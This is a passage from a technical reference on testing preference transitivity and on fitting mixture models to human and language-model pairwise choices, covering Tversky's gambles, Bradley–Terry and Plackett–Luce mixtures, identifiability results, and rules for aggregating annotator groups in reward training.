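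They therefore apply the random utility model to one person, who draws a new ranking at random for each choice. With five gambles, the triangle inequalities are a complete test of this model.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and found that six of the eight students violated at least one of these inequalities, but only Subject 3 did so significantly (*p* = 0.01). Subject 6 was borderline (*p* ≈ 0.05). Tversky had screened out ten other students. If all ten would have passed, the result would be one failure among 18 people, which is about what a 5% test produces by chance.

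### Why ordinary tests misstate the evidence

Transitivity is difficult to test because it consists of inequalities. One such inequality is that a person chooses a over b at least half the time. The usual test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best unrestricted fit and the best fit that obeys the inequality. If the true rate is exactly half, the observed rate obeys the inequality in half of all samples, and the statistic is then zero. In the other half, it follows the usual chi-square distribution, so the correct 5% cutoff is 2.71, not 3.84.

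With several inequalities, the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, called *chi-bar-square*. The weights depend on which inequalities are close to their limits. For Subject 3, who violated seven triangle inequalities, an ordinary chi-square test with seven degrees of freedom would give a *p*-value of about 0.17, instead of the 0.01 from chi-bar-square.

Iverson and Falmagne (1985) applied the correct distribution to Tversky's test of weak transitivity. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations Tversky reported remained significant. Tversky's calculation also exaggerated how far some students were from transitivity. For Subject 4, he reported a statistic of 15.9, which corresponds to the ranking e, d, c, b, a. But the ranking c, d, e, b, a fits much better, with a statistic of only 2.6.

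A Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) favoured Tversky's conclusions again. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it didn't include the random-ranking model among the alternatives.

An analyst will also find too many violations if they pick the strongest cycle after seeing the data and test it as if it had been the only candidate. Five gambles form ten triples, each of which can cycle in two directions. If someone chose at random, their majority choices would contain at least one cycle about 88% of the time, ignoring ties. Regenwetter and colleagues avoid this problem by testing all the inequalities together. The objection applies less to Tversky, because he predicted the direction of the cycles in advance.

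### The experiment without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles. A computer alternated between the sets and added unrelated gambles, for a total of 818 choices per person.

| Set of gambles | Violated at least one inequality | Significant violations |
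|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Cash gambles with equal expected values | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates for goods such as coffee or books | 6 of 18 | 0 |

The random-ranking model passed the test on all three sets for 17 of the 18 students. Both significant violations came from Respondent 16. Regenwetter and colleagues treat them as false positives, since 54 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three. But both *p*-values were below 0.01, and two such results from the same person would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 experiments of this size. Respondent 16 may therefore be a real exception, unless another assumption of the test failed.

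Passing the test is limited evidence for the model because the test can miss real violations. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated its power by drawing 1,000 tables of choice probabilities at random from those that the model forbids, and the test rejected the model 77% of the time. People with real cycles may violate the inequalities by much less than a random table does. For example, if someone chooses cyclically among three options, following the cycle 75% of the time for each pair, the three rates add up to 2.25. With 20 choices per pair, a test of that triple alone would detect the violation less than half the time.

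They also examined 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people and found only four significant violations. Results from studies of individuals varied more. None of five people in a study by Tsai and Böckenholt (2006) violated the model significantly, but four of 12 gray jays in Waite's (2001) study of food-hoarding choices did.

### Are repeated choices independent?

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that weak transitivity is a poor test but makes the same objection to the triangle inequality. Suppose two people each judge three pairs once per block for 100 blocks. The first person's answers within a block always fit a ranking, while the second person's never do.

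| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Blocks with the ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Blocks with the ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Blocks with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Blocks with the reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Overall rates for A over B, B over C, C over A | 66%, 67%, 67% | 66%, 66%, 66% |

Both people satisfy the triangle inequality, and their overall rates are almost identical. An analyst has to keep the answers from each block together to tell the two people apart.

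The random-ranking test also assumes that a person's choices are independent, as if they drew a new ranking for every question. Regenwetter and colleagues placed other gambles between the repetitions to make independence more plausible, but Birnbaum points out that they didn't test it. If each of Tversky's students drew a new ranking only once per weekly session, their 20 choices per pair would give only five independent observations, and the standard errors would be twice as large. Such dependence could also explain why Respondent 16 failed twice.

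Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*, in which a person has fixed preferences within a block but sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. The preferences may be cyclic and can change between blocks. The experimenter estimates the error rate *e* by asking about the same pair twice in a block. The two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so if they differ 32% of the time, the error rate is 20%.

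With that error rate on every pair, a person with a fixed cyclic preference would show a cycle in 52% of blocks, and a person with a fixed ranking would show one in 16%. Twenty blocks would usually distinguish them. But an experiment has to measure each pair's error rate, because a person with a fixed ranking can produce many more cycles if one pair is much harder to judge than the others.

Birnbaum illustrates the difference with hypothetical data from 200 blocks. The choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality, but the same cycle appears in 71 blocks. If the choices were independent, we would expect it in 55. The best-fitting transitive version of the true-and-error model predicts 49, while a version in which the person truly has the cyclic preference in about two-thirds of the blocks predicts 71.

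Nobody can apply this analysis to Tversky's experiment, because the surviving data don't show which answers came from the same block. Birnbaum reports that the assumption of independent errors fits available data from other experiments better than the assumption of independent choices. He still agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitive preferences is weak.

### Testing for transitivity instead of against it

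These tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so almost anyone can look transitive in a small experiment. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead takes a violation of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis and concludes that weak transitivity holds only if that hypothesis is rejected.

For each triple, the test measures how far the observed choice rates are from the nearest violation, again using twice the difference in log-likelihood. The smallest of these values is the test statistic. The 5% cutoff *c* is about 4.23, which solves

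$$\tfrac12 P(\chi^2_1>c)+\tfrac14 P(\chi^2_2>c)=0.05.$$

Looking for the worst triple is safe here because the test confirms transitivity only if even that triple is far enough from a violation. Toyoda proved that adding options doesn't raise the worst-case rate of false confirmations if choices are independent and every pair is compared the same number of times.

Toyoda evaluated the test only on simulated data, where the rate of false confirmations stayed close to 5% even in the least favourable case. Applied to Subject 8, the test gives a statistic of only 0.8, although this student's majority choices follow the ranking a, b, c, e, d without exception. With 20 choices per pair, the test can confirm transitivity only if the top option in every triple beats the bottom one at least 15 times, and this student chose c over d only 12 times. If every observed rate were 60%, each pair would need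 about 105 comparisons to reach the cutoff.

A positive result would rule out majority cycles for the options tested, but a negative result wouldn't show that a person has cyclic preferences, because the professor with three consistent rankings would also get one.

### The same gambles put to language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles of this kind to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are much older than today's leading systems. They used five sets of gambles and wrote the prizes and probabilities in six formats. Each model made 20 choices per pair in each format, ten in each order of presentation, for 60,000 choices across all models.

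Song and colleagues tested weak transitivity and the random-ranking model with *Bayes factors*, which measure how well a restricted model predicts the data compared with a model that allows any choice rates. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as a violation. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were that low, ten for the random-ranking model and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from models tuned for chat or instructions rather than from base models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt showed prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages, so the wording may have mattered as well as the gambles.

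The low number of violations doesn't show that the language models had stable preferences, because a language model that always picked the first gamble in the prompt would also fit the random-ranking model. Its choice rate would be 50% for every pair once the two presentation orders were combined, as we would expect if all rankings were equally likely. It would pass the test even though, as Song and colleagues note, only about 5% of all possible tables of choice rates for five options fit the random-ranking model. The base models also had to answer with a single token, because some of them otherwise produced unusable text. To interpret their results, we would need to know how often each model's choice changed when the gambles swapped places.

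### Cyclic preferences or changing ones

Later studies disagree about Tversky's explanation. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a simplified additive difference model to six replications of his gambling task. It described most people's choices very well, and many of them violated weak transitivity in the way it predicted. By contrast, Birnbaum (2010) found in three new tests that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. *Risky decision making* (2016) also cites several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment that did not reproduce his pattern.

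People may compare gambles one attribute at a time without using a strict threshold, which would partly reconcile these results. Ranyard and Taylor's results make it plausible that some people produce majority cycles when an experimenter designs the gambles to produce them. The evidence that those people hold cyclic preferences at any one moment is much weaker, since a ranking that changes over time can explain nearly all the individual human data that Regenwetter and colleagues examined. Subject 3 and Respondent 16 are the clearest exceptions, but their results depend on treating repeated choices as independent.

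The evidence for changing rankings is also incomplete, because the choice rates that fit them can come from someone whose answers form a cycle in every block. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that repeat each pair within a block and keep that block's answers together. Ordinary annotation data can't be used for this, because an annotator rarely judges the same pair more than once.

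## Two hidden groups of annotators: what a mixture can recover

Suppose 30% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 4, while the other 70% prefer B by a gap of 1. A's average reward is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 higher than B's. But the first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second picks it 26.9% of the time, so A wins only 48.3% of the pooled comparisons, and a single Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward 0.07 below B's. A mixture with separate rewards for each group can represent both the win rate and the average, but an analyst has to find the groups first.

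### Two mixture formulas

In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, group *g* makes up a share *α*_g of the population and has its own scores. With *F* for the logistic link, the pooled choice probability is

$$P(A,B) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, F\big(u^{(g)}_A - u^{(g)}_B\big).$$

A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each group its own weights:

$$P(i_1 \succ \cdots \succ i_K) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{w^{(g)}_{i_j}}{w^{(g)}_{i_j} + \cdots + w^{(g)}_{i_K}}.$$

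The sum over groups is outside the product because each whole ranking comes from one annotator, who belongs to one group. Both mixtures can produce majority cycles, but they are still random utility models, so they can't violate regularity.

Fang and colleagues call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze". Adding a group adds parameters, and many different sets of groups can nearly fit the same data.

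### Fitting the groups step by step

If we knew each annotator's group, we could fit a separate model to each group's answers. If we knew the models, we could work out which group each annotator probably belongs to. The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm alternates between these two tasks. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a version that trains one language model per group by DPO. With reward models instead, the steps are:

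1. Choose the number of groups, and start with a guess at each group's share and rewards.
2. For each annotator *i*, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given all the choices *c* that the annotator made. This is the expectation step, and it uses Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ig} = \frac{\alpha_g \prod_j P_g(c_{ij})}{\sum_h \alpha_h \prod_j P_h(c_{ij})}.$$

3. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit each group's rewards to all the comparisons, with annotator *i*'s comparisons weighted by *γ*_ig. This is the maximization step.
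4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates match our two groups. If an annotator picks the answer that the first group favours, the probability that she belongs to that group rises from 30% to 61%. If she does the same on two more questions that divide the groups equally sharply, the probability rises to 95%. In the next refit, 95% of the weight of her answers goes to the first group's rewards and 5% to the second's.

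Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. Chidambaram's team starts from clusters of similar responses. The analyst also has to choose the number of groups, for example by checking predictions on held-out annotators.

If each annotator compares A with B only once, the data don't contain enough information for the algorithm to recover the groups. Suppose we start from two equal groups that pick A 60% and 40% of the time. After one round, the estimated groups have shares of 49.7% and 50.3% and pick A 58.3% and 38.4% of the time. Together they reproduce the pooled rate of 48.3% exactly, so the algorithm stops. But the true shares are 30% and 70%, and the estimated groups put A's average reward 0.07 below B's when it is actually 0.5 above. A different starting guess would have produced different groups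 that fit the data equally well.

Three answers per annotator would solve this problem. In our population, 48.3% of annotators pick A on one try, 34.0% pick it on both of two tries, and 29.8% pick it on all of three. Only one pair of groups matches all three figures. With *G* groups, the method needs 2*G* − 1 answers per annotator. The method assumes that each annotator's answers are independent given the group's preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the fit will exaggerate how firmly the groups disagree.

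### Why pooled pairs hide the average reward

The average reward is a common target for training because it adds up what everyone gains and loses, but pooled comparisons can't determine it in general. Suppose everybody in a second population prefers B by a gap of 0.07. A wins 48.3% of the time both there and in our population, so even unlimited comparisons of A with B would look the same. Yet A has the higher average reward in our population, and B has the higher average in the second.

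The logistic curve causes the difficulty. Raising a person's reward gap from 1 to 4 quadruples that person's contribution to the average, but raises their choice probability only from 73% to 98%. Halpern and colleagues note that the win rate doesn't determine the average for any link function that isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can always learn even the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous link annotators follow.

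*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard Bradley–Terry fit gives more weight to people who waver than to people who nearly always choose the same way. The result assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. Bradley–Terry then recovers a weighted average of people's tastes, in which each person's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the comparisons, where *p* is their choice probability. If a person's rewards for two answers differ by 1, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.197. If they differ by 4, it is 0.018, about one-eleventh as much.

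Average reward also weights the two groups questionably, because reward gaps measure how consistently annotators choose rather than how strongly they feel. If the 70% in our example care just as much as the other 30% but click carelessly, the average gives their preferences too little weight, and B may be the right answer after all.

The standard fit also depends on which answers annotators compared, because it ranks answers by Borda score. Shirali's team estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as a rival could change the Borda order for 306 of these questions and the top option for 136, even though the average reward would stay the same.

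### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues recover the order of the average rewards by assuming that tastes are symmetric. This means that people whose rewards differ from the average in one direction are as common as people whose rewards differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Normally distributed tastes, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy this condition.

Under symmetry, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average reward. If two answers have equal averages, each person who prefers the first by *d* has a counterpart who prefers the second by *d*. Their probabilities of choosing the first answer are *F*(*d*) and *F*(−*d*), which add up to 1, so together they choose each answer half the time on average. Raising the first answer's average raises everybody's probability of choosing it, which gives it a majority.

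The sign estimator therefore looks for rewards that agree with as many votes as possible:

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big],$$

where *Y* is 1 if the annotator chose *y* and −1 if they chose *y*′. Unlike the logistic loss, this objective ignores the size of the reward gap. If every answer has its own free score, it selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which voting theorists call Kemeny's rule.

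An example with three answers shows the difference. Half the annotators give A a reward of 3.2 and half give it −2.8, so its average is 0.2. Everyone gives B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −1. A beats B 50.9% of the time and C 56.4% of the time, while B beats C 73.1% of the time. Bradley–Terry puts B 0.21 above A because B beats C more often than A does. The sign estimator ranks A first, which matches the average rewards.

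The sign estimator fails in our 30–70 example because tastes there aren't symmetric. The first group's gap is 3.5 above the average, the second group's is 1.5 below it, and the groups differ in size. B has the majority, so the sign estimator picks B, just as Bradley–Terry does. Symmetry is least plausible when a minority cares intensely about an issue and most people hardly care, which is also when the average and the majority are most likely to disagree. A true majority cycle would refute symmetry, because under symmetry the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average, and averages can't form a cycle.

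The method is also harder to compute because its objective changes in jumps. Aouad's team therefore replaces the sign with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. They prove that if rewards are linear in known features and some further conditions hold, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified Bradley–Terry fit. The estimator recovers only the direction of the average taste, so the developer has to choose the size of the rewards separately.

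To test it, Aouad and colleagues built 200 simulated people from survey answers and had GPT-4o-mini estimate their preferences between chatbot responses. The standard fit ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average reward, and the sign estimator about 8%, even though the tastes weren't exactly symmetric. A two-group EM fit fell in between, and fits with three or five groups did worse than the two-group fit. The test was easier than real reward training because the tastes came from a linear model and the estimators fitted the same kind of model. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions of votes in real human feedback, but this doesn't show that the method recovers average rewards, since real annotators' rewards are unknown.

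### What several answers from the same person add

Shirali and colleagues instead collect more information about the annotators. Their first method adjusts DPO for the spread of tastes. If *d̄* is the average reward gap between two answers and *V* is its variance across people, the win rate is approximately

$$F(\bar d) + \tfrac12 F''(\bar d)\,V.$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. When *d̄* is positive, the second term is negative, because the curve flattens and strong supporters add less to the win rate than opponents subtract from it. Pairs of answers from the same person can determine *V*, which anonymous comparisons can't. If people repeat their answers more often than the pooled rates imply, their tastes must differ.

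In our example, the correction lowers the predicted win rate, but not enough. Ordinary DPO predicts a 62.2% win rate at the true average gap of 0.5. The formula Shirali's team uses to estimate *V* gives 1.9 instead of the true 5.25, because it assumes the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of people's gaps. With that estimate, the corrected win rate is 56.7%, still above the actual 48.3%. In the team's own simulations, a stronger correction than the one derived from theory improved the results.

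Their second method is exact but requires a representative of every group to judge every pair. Assume the groups are equally large and that each follows Bradley–Terry. With *d*_g for group *g*'s gap between A and B, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are

$$\prod_g \frac{F(d_g)}{F(-d_g)} = \prod_g e^{d_g} = \exp\Big(\sum_g d_g\Big).$$

The log odds among unanimous panels therefore equal the average gap times the number of groups. A developer can recover the policy that maximises average reward, still with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, by training only on the unanimous pairs.

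This discards a lot of data. A panel of ten that represented our population would include three people from the first group and seven from the second. If the panel were unanimous, the odds that it chose A rather than B would be *e*⁵, or 148 to 1, which correctly favours A. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

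Their test with Llama 3 8B used three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the simulated answers to each pair until all three groups agreed, so every pair got a label and the comparison leaves out the work of collecting the discarded answers.

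Developers who know each annotator's group can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the rewards. They can then relabel the comparisons using this average and train on all of them.

### Rankings of three reveal a split that pairs hide

The two groups from the start of this reference, who rank three answers ABC and CBA, split every pair 50–50, as people with no preference would. This is still true with noise, for example when half the annotators follow Plackett–Luce with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half follow it with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

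| | Even split | Universal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairwise rate | 50% | 50% |
| Rankings ABC and CBA | 21.4% each | 16.7% each |
| Each of the other four rankings | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| B chosen as the favourite | 28.6% | 33.3% |

A test at the 5% level would need rankings from about 310 annotators to detect the split with 80% probability. If annotators reported only their favourite, it would need about 940. If each annotator made only one comparison, no number of annotators would be enough.

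Asking each annotator about the same pair twice could also reveal the two groups, just as it would separate students who each waver between London and Paris from students who disagree with each other.

Detecting that groups exist is easier than working out what they want. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, construct mixtures that no ranking data can tell apart. Their recipe gives this pair of populations when annotators rank three answers:

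| Population | Group | Share | Weight of A | Weights of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 each |
| First | 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 each |
| Second | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 each |
| Second | 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 each |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%, and B and C are equally common in the other places. Each of the six rankings therefore has the same probability in both populations. But every group in the first population prefers A, while a fifth of the people in the second prefer B and C to A. A developer who wanted to protect minorities couldn't tell from these rankings whether one existed. The averages are less ambiguous here, since A leads B by 0.83 in the first population and 0.74 in the second.

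### Reconciling the identifiability results

Published results on mixtures seem to contradict each other, but they make different assumptions about the groups, the number of answers and what each annotator supplies. Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of three answers can't identify two groups, while Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices among three answers can, and that pairs are insufficient. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies two groups from pairs alone.

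| Source | Groups | Answers in total | Data from each annotator | Can the data identify the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | *k* Plackett–Luce groups | At most 2*k* − 1 | A full ranking | Not always |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two Plackett–Luce groups | At least 4 | A full ranking | Always |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two Bradley–Terry groups | At least 5 | One comparison | Almost always |
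| Zhang and colleagues | Two groups that follow Luce's axiom | At least 4 | One choice from three | Almost always |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Any distribution of tastes over known features | Unlimited | One comparison | Not always |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Any such distribution without extremely long tails | Unlimited, with features that vary freely | One choice from three | Always |

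"Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters. Researchers call this *generic identifiability*. If the groups' scores and shares were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues need five answers because with fewer, there are more unknowns than pairwise rates. With *n* answers, each of the two groups has *n* − 1 unknown scores, and one group's share is also unknown, which makes 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Pairwise data provide *n*(*n* − 1)/2 rates, so four answers give six rates for seven unknowns, and five give ten rates for nine. Having enough rates doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang's team used algebraic geometry to prove that the solution is almost always unique. By the same count, three groups would need at least seven answers, but the theorem covers only two groups.

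Opposite tastes in equal numbers are among the exceptions, and Chidambaram's proof that pairs are insufficient uses this case, so the two results agree. Copied answers are another exception. If every answer in our 30–70 example were an exact copy of A or B, we would learn no more from a thousand answers than from two, because annotators would split either 50–50 or 48.3–51.7 on every pair. Real data will rarely match an exception exactly, but data close to one can require an enormous number of comparisons to separate the groups.

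The five answers must also all respond to the same prompt, but a typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt. Each prompt therefore adds one rate and more than one unknown, so an analyst can identify groups only by assuming that tastes carry over from one prompt to another. A reward network that processes all prompts makes this assumption implicitly.

Chidambaram and colleagues treat each reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. Annotators see three responses at a time, and the responses vary between annotators. The theorem, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, requires the features to vary freely in every direction, including among responses that hardly differ. It also requires the developer to assign prompts and responses without regard to people's tastes. Zhao's construction uses the same three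 answers every time and no features, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Under the linear model, pairwise comparisons cannot fully identify the mix of tastes among annotators, however many different responses they see. Because *F*(*t*) + *F*(−*t*) = 1, two people with exactly opposite tastes choose each response in any pair with an average probability of 50%. Pairwise data can therefore show at most how much more common each taste is than its opposite. For example, adding equal numbers of people with opposite tastes pulls every choice rate towards 50%, and adding the same total number of indifferent people instead would have the same effect.

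This cancellation does not hide the average taste, because opposite tastes also cancel in the average. For pairs with very small reward gaps, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, so the win rate is about one half plus a quarter of the average gap. If we could make A and B a tenth as different, the gaps in our example would be 0.4 and −0.1, and A would win 51.2% of the time. Fitting Bradley–Terry to this win rate would give a gap of 0.048. Multiplying by ten gives 0.48, close to the true average gap of 0.5.

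This explains how the average can be identified from pairs in a linear model but not from repeated comparisons of the same two answers. The method has limited practical use, because distinguishing 51.2% from an even split takes about 13,000 comparisons, and because it assumes that the noise stays the same as answers become more alike. The corrected typo is a counterexample to that assumption, since people judge near-copies much more consistently than unrelated answers.

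Chidambaram and colleagues describe a third option, in which a developer learns each person's tastes from many of that person's comparisons. These comparisons must cover at least as many independent directions as there are features. Aouad's team used 2,880 features from a language model, far more than the number of useful comparisons most people would be willing to make.

Chidambaram's team tested whether giving annotators a third option helps recover hidden groups. They simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each annotator made one choice. When annotators chose between two options, the EM fit predicted the two opposite groups' preferences correctly 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. When they chose among three, it was correct 58.4% of the time for both groups. Models trained on the true group labels scored 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third option closed only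 part of the gap. Some of the gain may also have come from having more information in each choice, whether or not the groups were identifiable.

### Combining the groups again

After estimating the groups, developers still have to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size and summaries of three lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
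|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Bradley–Terry ranks medium first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. The average reward favours either short or long.

A rule that protects the worst-off group also selects medium, because every group then gets a reward of 1, while any other choice leaves some group with less. But comparisons can't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. If we add 10 to all three of the third group's rewards, nobody's choices change, but the worst-off group is now always one of the other two. Alternating equally between short and long summaries gives each of those two an expected reward of 2, compared with 1 from medium, so the rule no longer selects medium. Shirali's team proves that, under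 weak conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards separately for each response can avoid this problem only if it is a weighted sum. Weighting each person equally gives the average.

*Min-max regret*, the rule that Chidambaram and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on the zero point. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it actually gets, so any constant added to its rewards cancels. In the example, always writing medium leaves the first two groups with a regret of 3, and always writing short or always writing long leaves one group with a regret of 4. Choosing between short and long at random reduces the largest regret to 2. (These figures ignore the penalty for moving away from the original policy.) To approximate this rule, Chidambaram's team trains in rounds, giving more weight in each new round to annotators from groups with high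 regret.

Doubling a group's rewards still doubles its regret, so the rule, like the average, favours groups that choose consistently, because their fitted rewards are larger. The rule also protects every group equally, whatever its size. If the EM fit splits off a tiny group because of a few odd annotators, that group can influence the final policy as much as a group containing half the population.

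The developer could instead keep a separate model for each group, writing long summaries for the first, short ones for the second and medium ones for the third. This avoids the compromise, but the developer must train and store several models and find out which group each user belongs to. A few choices may be enough to identify a user's group, using the same calculation as the expectation step. Shirali's team points out that a single policy may still be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

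### The price of not knowing the groups

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average reward a method can lose when it sees only pooled comparisons. It scales each person's rewards to between 0 and 1 and assumes that a person chooses a response with reward *r* over one with reward *r*′ with probability *F*(*η*(*r* − *r*′)), where a larger *η* means more decisive choices. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the method's policy.

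To put our example on this scale, let *η* be 4. A gives 30% of people a reward of 1 and the rest nothing, while B gives 70% a reward of 0.25 and the rest nothing. A's average reward is 0.30 and B's is 0.175. Bradley–Terry training without a penalty picks B, so the best average is about 1.7 times the one it achieves.

The loss can grow when people choose more decisively. Let *η* be 10, and suppose A gives 19% of people a reward of 1 while B gives everyone else a reward of 0.05. B wins 50.4% of comparisons, but A's average reward is 4.7 times as high. The small group can hardly show how much it cares, because its probability of choosing A is already close to 100%.

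Halpern and colleagues summarise the general bounds for policies trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least about *η*/2 |
| Nash learning | About *η*/2 |
| Bradley–Terry training | At least about *η*, and at most proportional to *η*² |

The figures with *η* and *η*/2 are approximations for large *η*. Nash learning is therefore optimal by this standard, and Bradley–Terry's distortion can be at least twice as large. The table does not show whether Bradley–Terry's distortion grows in proportion to *η* or faster.

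The difference grows when a developer limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, as is usual in practice. Gölz and colleagues found that standard reward training then has exponentially worse distortion than Nash learning. The distortion of reward training has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the compared responses independently from the same distribution.

These are worst-case results, so they don't predict the loss on a typical dataset. The lower bound for all methods also applies only when each annotator supplies a single comparison. If the groups' choices follow the assumed model, collecting several answers linked to each annotator, or rankings of enough responses, can identify the groups and remove the reason for the loss.

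## Mixtures fitted to real choices: what gains were measured

A mixture includes the single model as a special case, so it can fit the training data at least as well. Its gains therefore count only if they also appear on held-out data. Chawla and colleagues ran this test on choices by language models, and several teams have done so for reward models.

### Four tasks for seven language models

Chawla's team had seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compare all 1,225 pairs among 50 items in each task. Depending on the task, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the pedestrian whom a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians come from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors made the same kind of choice, so the team could analyze human answers too.

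The team repeated the analysis within each of the eight combinations of order and wording to control for both. They also labelled the items with random letters, but their published procedure draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every comparison of that pair. The team did not check for bias towards particular letters. If a model tends to choose A over Q, repeating the comparison won't average this out, and it will look like a preference for one of the items.

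They then tested whether a single scale could explain the choices. For every three items, they measured how far the rate of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell below the minimum that strong transitivity requires. If the top item beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the bottom 60% of the time, and the top beats the bottom only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they fitted an increasing curve that predicts each choice rate from the difference in Borda scores, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and compared their average shortfalls with that of the real data. The real shortfall was larger in every model and task, typically by between 0.02 and 9 points, and the excess was significant at the 5% level within every combination of order and wording.

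This is good evidence against a single scale with independent, identically distributed noise, but it doesn't show that a model has several orderings. Each Moral Machine item combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so the same athlete can appear once crossing legally and once crossing illegally. A model might always choose to hit the athlete crossing illegally in that pair but choose inconsistently between the athlete and a doctor. Its choices would violate strong transitivity for the same reason as in the corrected typo example, even with one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from several orderings.

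Majority cycles would be stronger evidence, because correlated normal noise can't produce them. In the team's one example, GPT-OSS 20B would hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the team doesn't report how many of the 19,600 triples formed by the 50 items contain a cycle.

### A mixture with coin tosses

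Language models sometimes refuse to judge a moral dilemma and state that they are picking at random. Chawla's team therefore added a random-choice term to each Bradley–Terry component:

$$P(A,B) = \sum_g \alpha_g\Big[\frac{q_g}{2} + (1-q_g)\,F\big(u^{(g)}_A - u^{(g)}_B\big)\Big].$$

Component *g* tosses a coin with probability *q*_g and otherwise follows its own scores. If *q*_g is 0.2, it chooses even a very strongly preferred option only 90% of the time. In pairwise data, these coin tosses look exactly like two extra components with equal shares and opposite scores, which cancel out. The number of components therefore depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions. The team allowed up to five components and used a prior that favours fewer.

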